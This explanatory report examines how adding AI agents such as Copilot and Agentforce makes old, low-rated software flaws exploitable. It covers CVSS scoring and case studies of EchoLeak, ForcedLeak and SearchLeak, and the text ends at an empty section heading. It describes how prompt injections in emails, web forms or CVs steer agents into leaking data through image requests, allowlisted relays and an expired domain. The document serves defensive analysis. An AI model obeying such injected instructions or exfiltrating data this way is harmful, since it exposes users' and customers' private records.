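# How adding an AI agent to existing software changes which old bugs can be exploited

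## How bugs are rated and what an agent adds

Software that has been in use for years usually contains flaws that its makers know about but have never fixed. In most cases, someone judged, often correctly, that an attacker could do little with them. Software companies are now adding AI agents to these products, which are language models that can open files, change records and fetch web pages on a user's behalf. Adding an agent can make the old judgement wrong even if the flawed code has not changed. An attacker who once needed an account on the machine and a careless colleague to exploit a flaw may need neither if the agent reads strangers' text and acts on it.

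A dormant bug is a flaw already in a product that does little harm in the setting where someone first judged it. Exploitability is how easily an attacker can turn a flaw into harm in a given setting. Severity is a rating that combines exploitability with the resulting harm.

### From discovery to a public record

The person who finds a flaw may be an employee, a customer, an outside researcher or, increasingly, someone using an AI system to search the code. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck says AI-assisted searching found most of 2026's new vulnerabilities, according to *100.000 CVEs* (2026) from the German news site KIberblick. By custom, the finder usually tells the supplier privately and keeps quiet for an agreed period, called an embargo, while the supplier prepares a fix, though practice varies a good deal.

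Once the flaw is public, or about to be, it needs a shared name. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, an international voluntary effort, supplies these names. Each CVE is a public identifier for one disclosed vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) set out who may issue one. A numbering authority is an organisation permitted to assign identifiers within a stated field. For a commercial product it is often the supplier, which then gets the first chance to assign. If the flaw is already public and the supplier declines, or stays silent for 72 hours, a supervising body decides whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, directs another authority to issue the identifier. If the supplier is not a numbering authority and will not ask for an identifier or cannot be reached, the discoverer can apply directly to MITRE, the programme's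 secretariat. After disclosing an identifier, the authority has 72 hours to publish a record that names at least one product and gives the type or cause of the flaw. The identifier stands whether the supplier repairs the flaw, offers a workaround or leaves it alone.

Many risky things never get a CVE. Under the same rules, behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability, and neither should a well-documented change that an authorised user makes to the default settings. Software that was never publicly available should not get identifiers. An old product can therefore carry a hazardous feature or a forgotten credential for years without any public trace. The rules also allow that "sociotechnical and other changes over time" may count as new vulnerabilities, as when faster computers made old encryption methods insecure. Adding an agent looks like such a change, though the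 programme does not include it among its examples.

Until April 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its own severity score for every CVE in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD), even where the numbering authority had supplied one. It stopped doing so after submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). Its staff now analyse only the records that meet priority criteria, and they moved the unanalysed backlog from before March 2026 into a category named "Not Scheduled". An obscure flaw may therefore have only the severity score its supplier gave it.

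### The base measures, worked through on one bug

That number normally comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), owned and maintained by the US non-profit FIRST, which rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 and above critical. In version 3.1, an analyst sets the base score by answering eight questions about the flaw. Four concern exploitability: the route of attack, its complexity, the privileges the attacker needs beforehand, and whether someone other than the attacker has to do something. Three concern harm to confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (whether the data can still be trusted) and availability (whether the system still works). The last, called scope, is whether the harm spreads to a system under separate control.

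In a hypothetical example, an accounting program runs on a shared office computer. When someone previews an invoice, the program briefly leaves a fragment of it in a folder that other accounts on that computer can read. To exploit this, an attacker needs an ordinary account on the same computer. A colleague has to open a preview, and the attacker has to look in the folder at the right moment, which the attacker can't control. The attacker then gets a fragment of an invoice they did not choose.

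FIRST assigns each answer a constant. The exploitability part is 8.22 multiplied by the constants for the first four answers:

8.22 × 0.55 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.62 ≈ 0.76

When scope does not change, the harm part is 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)], where C, I and A are the constants for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Here C is 0.22 and the others are zero, which gives 1.41. The analyst adds the two parts and rounds up to one decimal place, so the invoice bug scores 2.2. In the table below, the answers get worse one at a time, and each change carries over to the next.

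| Measure | Answer for the invoice bug | Worse answer | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack route | Attacker must be on the same computer | Attacker can work across a network | 2.6 |
| Complexity | Attacker must catch a passing moment | Attack works every time | 3.5 |
| Privileges needed | An ordinary account | No account | 4.3 |
| User interaction | A colleague must open a preview | Nobody else need do anything | 5.3 |
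| Confidentiality | A scrap of an invoice leaks | Every invoice leaks | 7.5 |
| Integrity | Attacker can change nothing | Attacker can change any record | 9.1 |
| Availability | Program keeps running | Attacker can shut it down | 9.8 |

A change of scope on top of all this would bring the score to the maximum of 10.

Because the exploitability constants are multiplied together, the effect of removing one obstacle depends on how many others remain. If the invoice bug stopped needing a colleague's help and nothing else changed, its score would rise from 2.2 to 2.5. If the other three obstacles were already gone, the same change would add a full point. The harm part of the score also limits the total. If only a little data can leak, the bug cannot score above 5.3 however easy the attack becomes, unless scope changes.

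The scores are less precise than their decimals suggest. FIRST's working group sorted real vulnerabilities into severity groups, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to tune the formula until it roughly reproduced the sorting, accepting errors of up to half a point. Version 4.0, which some newer records use, has slightly different criteria. According to Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*, they include separate ratings for harm to the vulnerable system and harm to other systems.

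A base score doesn't account for the setting in which a product runs. FIRST intends it to apply across all environments, assuming a reasonable worst case, and leaves each organisation to adjust it for local conditions. Suppliers typically publish only the base score. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." If a supplier later adds an agent to the accounting program, the flaw's public score stays at 2.2 until somebody rescores it.

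### Why mature products keep a backlog

Leaving low-rated flaws alone is mostly a sensible use of time. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a research organisation's running count, shows 17,223 new CVE records for November 2026, up from 3,009 in November 2025. Of the November 2026 records, 7,995 were rated high or critical and 786 were rated low. Each company has to deal with only some of these, but one that starts with the most severe may never reach the low-rated ones. DigiCert's *Assess severity of a vulnerability*, guidance for users of one commercial product, advises them to resolve low-rated issues "at your convenience". It describes these as issues that affect single users and need interaction or "significant prerequisites".

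Attackers ignore most flaws too. They exploited 422 of the more than 40,000 vulnerabilities published in 2025, or about 1%, according to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) puts the rate for the first half of 2026 at roughly 1.3%, so the proportion that attackers exploit has not risen in step with the number of new records.

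Patching software costs money and sometimes breaks it. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that a single AI model had found. It also describes a week in November 2026 when outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and others, apparently in part because of hurried patching. A maintainer who weighs the risk of an outage against a bug that involves only a fragment of an invoice will reasonably leave the bug unpatched.

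The published counts probably understate how many flaws suppliers leave unfixed. The CVE Program urges disclosure when a flaw could do significant harm or when outsiders need to act on it, and makes it optional otherwise, so a minor flaw may be recorded only in the supplier's internal tracker. The 1% figure reflects what attackers did with products as they were at the time, so it is weak evidence of whether attackers would exploit the same flaws after a supplier adds an agent.

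### What an agent is

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that reads a file, changes a record or fetches a web page.

Suppose the accounting program has an agent, and a user asks it which customers are late in paying. The product sends the model the question, the developer's standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a request to use one of the tools, such as the one that lists unpaid invoices. Ordinary program code runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then chooses the next step, which might be to open a customer's latest email to see whether a payment is on its way. The loop ends when the model produces an answer or the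 product stops it. Nobody wrote the sequence of steps in advance, and text that arrives at one step can influence every later one.

Tools let a misled model act directly, whereas without them it can give a bad answer but a person still has to act on it. Depending on the design, an agent may use the user's own permissions and reach whatever the user can, or it may have its own account, which may reach further than any one user's. Network access brings in outside text and gives data a way to leave.

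In *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of research on agent security, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) argue that this combination is why earlier defences can fail. An agent keeps its context from step to step and uses tools repeatedly, so there are more places where hostile text can enter and data can escape, and a small compromise early on can grow over the rest of the run. The invoice bug is a modest example. An agent with an ordinary account on the shared computer already has the local access and privileges the bug requires, so an outsider who could steer the agent would not need to obtain them separately.

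### How outside text can steer an agent

Attackers can steer agents because agents read untrusted content, which is text or data that someone other than the user or operator could have written. Examples include incoming email, web pages, shared documents and a customer's note on an invoice.

Prompt injection is untrusted content that a model treats as instructions. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a mild example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter uses a model to judge whether each CV meets a job's requirements, and one candidate hides text in their CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the application. If the model complies, the candidate gets an interview, and the recruiter may never learn why.

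The model cannot reliably identify the line as the candidate's. The developer's instructions, the user's question and the CV all reach it as one run of text, and it predicts what comes next. Xu and colleagues call this failure "instruction boundary collapse". SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form becomes a database command, can be reliably prevented because programmers can make the database treat the input purely as data. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equivalent fix, and advises designers to limit what the model can do if an injection succeeds. In the recruiter's system, the worst result is a wasted interview. If the model can call tools, designers should assume that an attacker could do as much harm as they could with direct access to those tools.

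Cross-site scripting is a related and much older flaw in which a web page, or a program that displays web content, runs an outsider's text as code. The code can then read or do whatever the page allows its legitimate user to read or do.

An allowlist is a list of the only things a program will accept, such as the addresses it may contact or the commands it may run. It is only as safe as its entries, since an approved website where anyone can post will also deliver text from strangers.

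An API key is a secret string that one program sends to another, like a password, to prove that it may use a service. Anyone who obtains the key can usually use the access it grants, which is why MITRE's service for CVE requests displays a new key only once, with a warning to store it securely.

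## What makes a bug dormant, and what ends its dormancy

The invoice bug scored 2.2 because few people could reach it and little could leak. A bug like this is dormant if it meets three conditions. It was in the product before the change under discussion, such as the addition of an agent. It did little harm before that change. And someone relied on it doing little harm, either by judging the bug itself, as when a maintainer closes a ticket without a fix, or by judging the whole product fit for use. Because the second kind of judgment covers undiscovered flaws too, a bug can be dormant before anyone knows it exists.

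The setting is everything outside the flawed code that affects whether an attacker can use the flaw to do harm. It includes who can reach the program, what the program has permission to do, what data is near it, which other software connects to it, what its users usually do and what attackers know. Dormancy ends when the setting changes in a way that makes serious harm possible and the flawed code has not changed. If a programmer rewrites the code and makes the flaw worse, the product has a new bug, and the old judgement was not wrong.

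"Little harm" has no sharp threshold. A CVSS score below 4.0, the low band, is a usable guide, though many risky features and forgotten credentials have no score.

### Exploitability depends on the setting

Suppose a company installs the accounting program on two computers. On the first, only the bookkeeper has an account, so nobody else can look in the folder where the invoice fragments appear. The second has accounts for 300 people. An attacker has almost no chance of exploiting the flaw on the first computer and a fair chance on the second. Exploitability therefore depends on who has access to the computer as well as on the flaw itself.

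A security engineer might object that this confuses the flaw with its exposure. Which input triggers the flaw and what the program then does wrong are properties of the code. Under CVSS, analysts use those properties to give the flaw one base score for every environment, assuming a reasonable worst case. On that view, exploitability is how easy the attack would be in the worst setting, which is the same for everyone.

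An analyst can only consider settings that somebody has thought of. Whoever scored the invoice bug ten years ago would have pictured a shared office computer, not a program that reads strangers' email and opens previews by itself. Dropping the word "reasonable" would not help, because many flaws are easy to exploit in the worst imaginable setting, and maintainers could no longer use the scores to decide which to fix first. A base score is a useful summary of the settings its author had in mind, but it needs to be reviewed when the product is used in other settings.

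### Four ways dormancy ends

The table shows four changes that could wake the invoice bug. Nobody touches the flawed code in any of them.

| What happens | Example with the invoice bug | CVSS base measure affected |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds the flaw | A colleague notices fragments of invoices in the shared folder | None |
| Someone connects it to something new | The company makes the folder available to every branch office | Attack route |
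| Its surroundings gain value | The invoices begin to include customers' bank details | Confidentiality |
| Someone removes a barrier | The program begins to preview every new invoice automatically | User interaction |

Discovery is the only one of these changes that nobody can reverse. The company can undo the others by disconnecting the folder, taking the bank details off the invoices or turning off automatic previews, which makes the bug dormant again without a patch. Once attackers know about the bug, the company has to fix it or rely on the remaining barriers.

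The easiest change to miss is probably an increase in what an attacker could gain from the bug. The program works as before and the same people can reach it, so nothing prompts a security review. For example, someone in finance may add bank details to an invoice template without ever having heard of the bug.

The categories overlap, since a new connection often removes a barrier too. An agent can cause three of the changes at once. Suppose the supplier of the accounting program adds an agent that reads customers' emails and drafts replies. This creates a new connection, because text from strangers now reaches an agent with an account on the shared computer. The agent opens previews as it works, so the attacker no longer has to wait for a colleague to open one. It also gathers each customer's whole payment history in one place, so there is more to steal.

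If an outsider could steer this agent and make it send out what it read, the bug would score 5.9 even if the attack still depended on timing. If the agent opened previews so often that timing no longer mattered, the bug would score 7.5. No one would need to discover a new flaw, because this one could have been in the supplier's bug tracker for years.

### Finding old bugs with AI

Much of the recent news about AI and old bugs concerns discovery. In October 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) disclosed four flaws in the core of the Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System (EPICS), open-source software that laboratories use to run particle accelerators and fusion experiments. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Long-Hidden Flaws Patched in EPICS Research Facility Control Software* that Cipher, an autonomous agent built by the security company Causal Security,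 had found the flaws.

The flaws were serious, scoring 9.8, 8.2, 7.5 and 7.5, according to ScanNetSecurity's *AI の「ハッカー」が広く使われる産業制御ソフトの深刻な脆弱性 4 件を 4 時間足らずで発見* (2026), a Japanese version of a report in The Register. The worst might let a remote attacker run their own code on a control system.

The flaws were also between 14.5 and 31.5 years old, according to a comment by Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software* (The IT Nerd, 2026). He said Cipher's search took three hours and 49 minutes. Krell did not find the flaws and did not explain how their ages were determined, so the ages are less certain than such precise figures would normally be.

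These bugs were dormant mainly because nobody knew about them until Cipher found them. No laboratory had added an agent to its control system, and the flaws gave an attacker the same powers after the search as before it. This report is about flaws that would become harder to exploit if the AI were removed. The EPICS flaws would have been just as dangerous if Causal Security had shut Cipher down the day after the disclosure. But if the supplier removed the agent from the accounting program, an attacker would again need an account on the computer and a colleague to open a preview.

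The EPICS case supports the point about settings, even for a flaw that scores 9.8. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan noted in *في أقل من 4 ساعات.. ذكاء اصطناعي يكشف 4 ثغرات* (2026) that nobody had reported an attack and that the practical danger varied between facilities. An attacker would first have to reach the affected services, and some laboratories isolate their control networks. The risk is greater at laboratories that don't, since, according to Krell, an attacker can reach all four flaws without logging in.

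A flaw can also persist long after it is discovered. The EPICS developers fixed the four flaws in version 7.0.11, but Krell points out that facilities keep the same installation for years because rebuilding a control system means stopping experiments. A similar delay could affect server firmware, the software that starts a server before its operating system loads. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that its staff, with the help of an internal research model, had found an 18-year-old flaw in EDK II, the open-source project on which most server firmware is based. The fix could take months to reach machines in use, according to Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026).

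Both cases bear on how long a maintainer can count on obscurity, though neither is evidence that adding an agent makes old bugs worse. If an AI system can search unfamiliar code in an afternoon, expecting nobody to notice a flaw is a poor reason to leave it in place. This applies to every product, including those without an agent. Shubham Raj, a co-founder of Causal Security, told The Register that attackers would not need deep knowledge of industrial equipment to exploit the EPICS flaws, and that AI systems might help them develop the attack.

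### An Excel flaw that worked through Copilot

CVE-2026-26144 is a better test of the definition. Microsoft patched it on 10 March 2026 and classed it as cross-site scripting in Excel, meaning that the program could treat an outsider's text as code. Copilot is Microsoft's AI assistant, and its Agent mode can carry out multi-step tasks in a document. Microsoft's advisory, which a public vulnerability database reproduces in GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2026-26144* (2026), warns that an attacker could potentially use the flaw to make Agent mode send data over the network when it was not supposed to. Microsoft called this a "zero-click" attack because the victim does not have to click on anything.

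Microsoft scored the flaw at 7.5. It judged that an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network with a simple attack that required neither an account nor any action by the user. The attack could leak a great deal of data, but the attacker could not alter anything or stop the program from working. The invoice bug's score of 7.5 came from these ratings.

Although 7.5 is below the critical range on the CVSS scale, Microsoft rated the flaw Critical under its own severity system, which is not based solely on the score. This was unusual. *The March 2026 Security Update Review* (2026), from TrendAI ZDI, lists four other information leaks in that month's release that scored 7.5, and Microsoft rated all four Important, one level lower. ZDI, the Zero Day Initiative, is a programme through which researchers report flaws to suppliers. Three of the four leaks were in a tool for managing connected devices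 and could expose authentication tokens, which are temporary credentials. The only other leak rated Critical, in a cloud service, scored 6.5.

The Zero Day Initiative's reviewer called the Excel bug "fascinating" and expected to see more attacks like it. The reviewer described the flaw itself as simple cross-site scripting and said that information leaks rarely get a Critical rating, but that this one deserved it because Copilot could send the data out. The reviewer also thought the attacker would probably get only what the logged-on user could already read, and so would gain no privileges, though Microsoft had not addressed that point. If the reviewer was right, the harm came from Copilot's ability to act on access the user already had, which for an office worker may include years of correspondence and every shared spreadsheet in the department.

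#### Two scores for one flaw

Some databases show a much lower severity score. GCVE's (2026) copy of the CVE record lists a 4.7 from the US National Vulnerability Database beside Microsoft's 7.5. There are probably two scores because Microsoft disclosed the flaw a month before NIST, which runs the US database, stopped routinely adding its own scores.

| Measure | Microsoft | National Vulnerability Database |
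|---|---|---|
| Attack route | Network | Network |
| Complexity | Low | Low |
| Privileges needed | None | None |
| User interaction | None | Required |
| Harm spreads to another system | No | Yes |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | Low |
| Base score | 7.5 | 4.7 |

The disagreement over how much data could leak accounts for most of the gap. Changing only the answer on data leakage would lower Microsoft's score to 5.3, while changing only the answer on user interaction would lower it to 6.5. Changing both would lower it to 4.3, and also counting the spread of harm to another system would raise it to 4.7.

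NIST gave no reasons in the record, so it is unclear whether its analyst took Copilot into account. Its answers look like a conventional assessment of cross-site scripting on a website, where a victim has to open a page and a limited amount of data leaks. The short description in the CVE record does not mention Copilot, so an analyst who relied on it could easily have scored the flaw as if there were no agent. In that case, 4.7 and 7.5 would be close to scores for the same flaw before and after the agent was added. But the record also links to Microsoft's advisory, which does mention Copilot, and the analyst may have read it and disagreed.

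Microsoft's advisory is the best starting point for anyone who has to act on the flaw. Microsoft can inspect the code, and it gave the flaw the higher score, so there is little reason to suspect it of playing the problem down. But it did not explain how a malicious spreadsheet could take effect without being opened. It also said the Preview Pane, which displays a file without fully opening it, was not a route for the attack. Perhaps Copilot could open the file, or perhaps "zero-click" meant no click after the user had opened it. In the second case, the National Vulnerability Database was right to say that the attack requires user interaction.

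#### How far the Adobe comparison goes

The same review covers Adobe's March 2026 patches, including fixes for 33 flaws in Experience Manager, a product that companies use to build and run websites. The reviewer dismissed these as simple cross-site scripting and "not too exciting", and Adobe gave the update a deployment priority of 3, its least urgent level. The reviewer used nearly the same words for another flaw that deserved a Critical rating, and cited an agent as the reason for the difference in severity.

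This is suggestive, but the two sets of flaws differ in too many other ways. Experience Manager runs on web servers, while Excel runs on people's own computers. Adobe and Microsoft use different rating systems, and the reviewer covered all 33 flaws in two sentences without assessing any individually. Cross-site scripting can also score highly with no agent involved. One such flaw in Microsoft's release that month, in its document-sharing server SharePoint, scored 8.1, higher than the Excel flaw, though Microsoft rated it only Important. Nobody has published a fair comparison, which would score one flaw in one version of Excel with Copilot on and off.

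#### What Microsoft did not publish

Sophos found it odd that the Excel flaw affected Microsoft 365, the subscription edition, but not the standalone edition of Office, since the other two Critical Office flaws that month affected both. Microsoft also did not list Excel as a separate affected product, despite the flaw's name. Sophos cautions that the names of Microsoft's vulnerabilities often don't match the products affected.

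There are at least two explanations. The flawed code may exist in both editions, with Microsoft listing only the one where Copilot made it matter. That would be a clear case of an agent ending a bug's dormancy. Or the code may exist only in the subscription edition, perhaps because Microsoft wrote it to connect Excel to Copilot. In that case the flaw was never dormant, because it was introduced with the agent, as an old type of mistake in new code.

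The flaw's age would help to decide between them, but Microsoft never gave it. The CVE record lists 16.0.1 as the first affected version, but this is weak evidence of when the flaw was introduced. The record gives a web address instead of a version number for the end of the range, so Microsoft probably filled in both fields from a template. Microsoft credited the discovery to an anonymous finder, and at the end of October 2026 the record still linked only to Microsoft's own advisory.

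Microsoft also never said whether the flaw could leak anything with Copilot turned off, or what kind of network request would have carried the data. There is also no attack to learn from. When Microsoft released the patch, it considered exploitation unlikely and knew of no working attack code. In late October, the record included a statistical forecast that put the chance of exploitation at about 1.3%.

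The public evidence on CVE-2026-26144 does not fully establish any of the three claims in the definition. It does not show that the flaw was in Excel before Copilot's Agent mode, or that anyone had relied on the flaw being harmless. The flaw would probably have done little harm without the agent, given the Zero Day Initiative's description and perhaps the score of 4.7, but nobody has demonstrated this. Microsoft did confirm that a familiar kind of flaw could cause serious harm through an agent. The case is therefore good evidence that an agent can make an ordinary bug more severe, but weaker evidence that this bug was old.

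## How network access turns a small flaw into a data leak

The request that would have carried data out of Excel could have been less obvious than an email. An outbound channel is any route by which data can leave a product. Some are features for sending things, such as email or file sharing. Others are requests that a program makes automatically while it displays or checks something, such as requests for an image, a font or a schema (a file describing how other data should be laid out).

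An image request can carry data because the program loading the image sends the image's address to a server, and the server's owner can log that address. If the address ends with a customer's bank balance, the owner learns the balance, even if the image doesn't exist.

### Reading and sending are separate powers

Suppose the accounting program shows each customer's logo on their invoices and loads it from an address the customer supplied. When the bookkeeper opens an invoice, the program requests the logo from the customer's server, so the customer learns that someone has opened it. They learn little else, because they wrote the address beforehand and it can contain only what they already knew.

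If the supplier adds an agent that can include images in its replies, the agent can write an image address after reading private data. A customer might write a note telling the agent to look up other customers' balances and put them in the address. The program loads images as it did before, but its image requests can now contain information the customer did not have.

An outsider can steal data through the agent only if the agent can both read the accounts and load images from anywhere. If it can read every account but can only show plain text to the bookkeeper, it might mislead the bookkeeper, but it can't pass anything to the outsider. The ability to load images from anywhere doesn't help the outsider either if the agent can read only the outsider's own note, because it then has nothing worth sending.

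Cross-site scripting can also give an outsider both powers, which is one reason websites use a Content Security Policy. This allowlist tells the browser which servers a page may load images, code and other material from. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, tells developers that its policy helps to prevent cross-site scripting and other code injection. A careless entry on the list matters little if nothing on the page gathers secrets. Before an agent is added, an attacker usually needs a second flaw to exploit that entry.

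### EchoLeak and the trusted relay

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak an employee's data. Copilot was a limited agent. It answered questions by searching the employee's mail, files and chats, but it could not send email on its own (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). To get the data out, the researchers therefore needed what *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) calls "an outgoing channel".

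The researchers' email contained instructions that Copilot followed when it retrieved the message while answering a question. Copilot then included an image address containing private data in its answer, and the employee's browser requested the image automatically. The researchers got past Microsoft's classifier for catching injected instructions and its filter for removing outside links. The Content Security Policy still stopped the browser from contacting their server, because it allowed images only from listed addresses, most of them Microsoft's.

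One of those addresses belonged to a service in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting product. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* quotes a Microsoft employee who described the service as a proxy that retrieves and stores outside images for link previews. The browser requested the image from the Teams service, as the policy allowed, and the Teams service requested it from the researchers' server. The researchers had earlier found a similar route through SharePoint, but it worked only if the targeted employee accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar site.

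The attack was "zero-click" in that the employee did not have to open the email or follow a link. They did have to ask Copilot something that led it to retrieve the email, as Aim's demonstration video shows. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot leak that required the user to click a link in Copilot's answer. Microsoft fixed that leak in July 2024.

#### Score, fix and exploitation

Microsoft gave EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) a severity score of 9.3. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, though both treated it as an attack over the network that needed no account and no user action. The difference seems to come from how each judged the harm. Under the CVSS formula, an easy attack of this kind that leaks a great deal of data scores 7.5 if the harm stays within one system and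 8.6 if it spreads to another. To reach 9.3, Microsoft must have counted both that spread and a small loss of integrity or availability.

Microsoft finished repairing its own servers in May 2025 and published the CVE on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that remove some links and images from outside content, and an option to stop Copilot from using outside messages in certain contexts. It is unclear from Microsoft's advisory and Ravia's report whether Microsoft also changed the Teams service or took it off the list.

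There is no known exploitation of the flaw. Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists it as not exploited, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Microsoft was in the best position to know because it ran both Copilot and the Teams service, but outsiders can't check its account.

#### Whether the Teams service was a dormant bug

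Four years earlier, on 10 March 2021, the German security firm Positive Security had reported a flaw in Teams link previews to Microsoft. According to the firm's *MS Teams* (2021), the service that built the previews did not filter the addresses it was asked to fetch, so an outsider could use it to probe Microsoft's internal network. Microsoft closed the case 15 days later without a patch, and the flaw was still there when the firm tested again that December. Even Positive Security thought the four problems it had found in the feature had "a limited impact".

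This looks like a clear example of a dormant bug, since Microsoft knew about it and chose not to fix it. The web addresses in the 2021 and 2025 reports are so similar that they probably belong to two functions of one service, although neither Microsoft nor the researchers have confirmed this.

Positive Security reported that the link-preview service could reach inside Microsoft's network, but EchoLeak used it to reach the public internet, which is what a link-preview service is for. If Microsoft had fixed the 2021 flaw by blocking internal addresses, EchoLeak would probably still have worked. Fetching outside images through Microsoft's servers also protected users by hiding their network addresses from whoever hosted the image.

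EchoLeak worked in 2025 because the allowlist on Copilot's web page included a service that would forward requests to anyone. The service was older than Copilot, but the allowlist belonged to Copilot's own page, so Microsoft probably wrote or at least adapted it for the new product. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that an agent can make a harmless relay dangerous, but weaker evidence that an old judgement about a known bug went wrong.

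### ForcedLeak and the expired domain

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with a company's customer records. Many companies also use Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce feature that puts a form on a public website so potential customers can leave their details. The form's contents go straight into the company's records, where an agent may read them.

Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, reported a flaw in this arrangement on 28 July 2025. According to Noma's report, reposted on a security forum in *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025), an outsider could put instructions in the form. When an employee later asked Agentforce to deal with the enquiry, the agent followed the outsider's instructions as well as the employee's. In Noma's demonstration, it collected the email addresses of other potential customers and placed them in an image request.

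As with EchoLeak, a Content Security Policy limited where that request could go. One of the domains on Salesforce's list of allowed domains had expired, so anyone could buy it, and Noma did for $5. The browser still allowed requests to the domain because nobody had removed it from the list.

Noma's report rates ForcedLeak at 9.4 but doesn't explain how it reached that score. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* says the first rating was 9.1. Noma's report gives no CVE identifier, and Salesforce's *Security Advisories* had no entry for the flaw by early October 2025, so there is no separate score to compare.

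Salesforce bought the domain back. From 8 September 2025, it also blocked Agentforce from producing or contacting any web address not on a customer's list of trusted addresses. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce described this as protection against data leaving "after a successful prompt injection". The agent may still follow an attacker's instructions, but the restriction is meant to stop it from sending the attacker any data.

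In August 2025, Salesforce also began requiring a person's confirmation before its standard agents updated contact details, cancelled orders or reset passwords. That limits the damage an injected instruction can do to records, but it probably would not have stopped ForcedLeak, because the agent only had to read records and write a reply, and neither looked like a sensitive action.

#### Whether anyone exploited it

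No public report describes a real attack, but Salesforce has been less definite than Microsoft about whether one occurred. In SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*, its spokesperson described the company's investment in security but did not say whether anyone had exploited the flaw. Noma advised customers to search their existing records for suspicious submissions, which they would have little need to do if Salesforce had ruled out earlier attacks.

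The domain provides some indirect evidence. An attacker would have had to own it to use it, and it was for sale when Noma found it, so nobody was using it for this purpose then. Someone could have owned it earlier and let it lapse again. Registration records might settle the matter, but Noma did not publish any.

#### Whether the domain was harmful before Agentforce

An expired domain on an allowlist is a flaw even without an agent. If any Salesforce page still loaded a picture from the domain, the new owner could have replaced the picture. If an attacker had found a way to run code on a page, that code could have sent data to the domain. Both depend on something else being wrong or out of date, and there is no public evidence of either.

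Neither Salesforce nor Noma has said when Salesforce added the domain to the list, when the domain expired, or whether anything still used it. If it expired before Salesforce launched Agentforce, the list entry fits the definition of a dormant bug well, though there is no sign that anyone had assessed the entry. If it expired afterwards, the flaw appeared when the agent was already in place. Either way, the domain did little harm until an agent could gather customer data and put it in a request.

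Ravia told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak. Both agents did much the same thing, but the weaknesses in the allowlists need different fixes. Salesforce could have closed Noma's route by paying for a domain registration. Renewing every domain on Microsoft's list would not have stopped EchoLeak, because Microsoft still controlled the Teams service.

### Why allowlists go stale

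When an address is missing from an allowlist, something visibly breaks and a user complains, but leaving an unnecessary address on the list breaks nothing. People therefore have a reason to add entries and little reason to remove them.

Copilot's lists seem to have grown in this way. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* is a security researcher's account of Copilot flaws that Microsoft had patched by March 2026. It describes lists that varied between Copilot products and were often too permissive. They included addresses on a hosting service that Microsoft was retiring and addresses meant for internal testing. Some contained what looked like employees' usernames. The researcher concluded that nobody was controlling the lists tightly, which is a reasonable inference, though Microsoft has not explained how it maintains them.

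An old entry in a list of trusted addresses can also allow something that the person who added it never considered. Salesforce's trusted addresses apply across a customer's whole organisation, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. An administrator might have approved a partner's website years ago so that one page could show its logo. If the company then adopts Agentforce, the agent can send requests to that site too. The administrator would have asked whether the site might send in something harmful, but with an agent, somebody also has to ask who can read the requests that go out.

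A year after Microsoft repaired EchoLeak, researchers found another relay on Copilot's list: Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which would fetch an image from an outside address to analyse it. *SearchLeak* (2026), by the security company Varonis, describes how Copilot could leak a user's email after one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft site. Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026, in *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026).

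Varonis argues that the AI component made "classic bugs exploitable" when they would not otherwise have been. Its account supports this for the attack as a whole, which needed the injected instruction, a fault in how Copilot displayed its answers, and the relay through Bing. But "classic" describes the type of bug, and Varonis does not say how long these particular bugs had existed. It advises treating any allowlisted service that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible route for data to leave.

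### Whether blocking outbound traffic is enough

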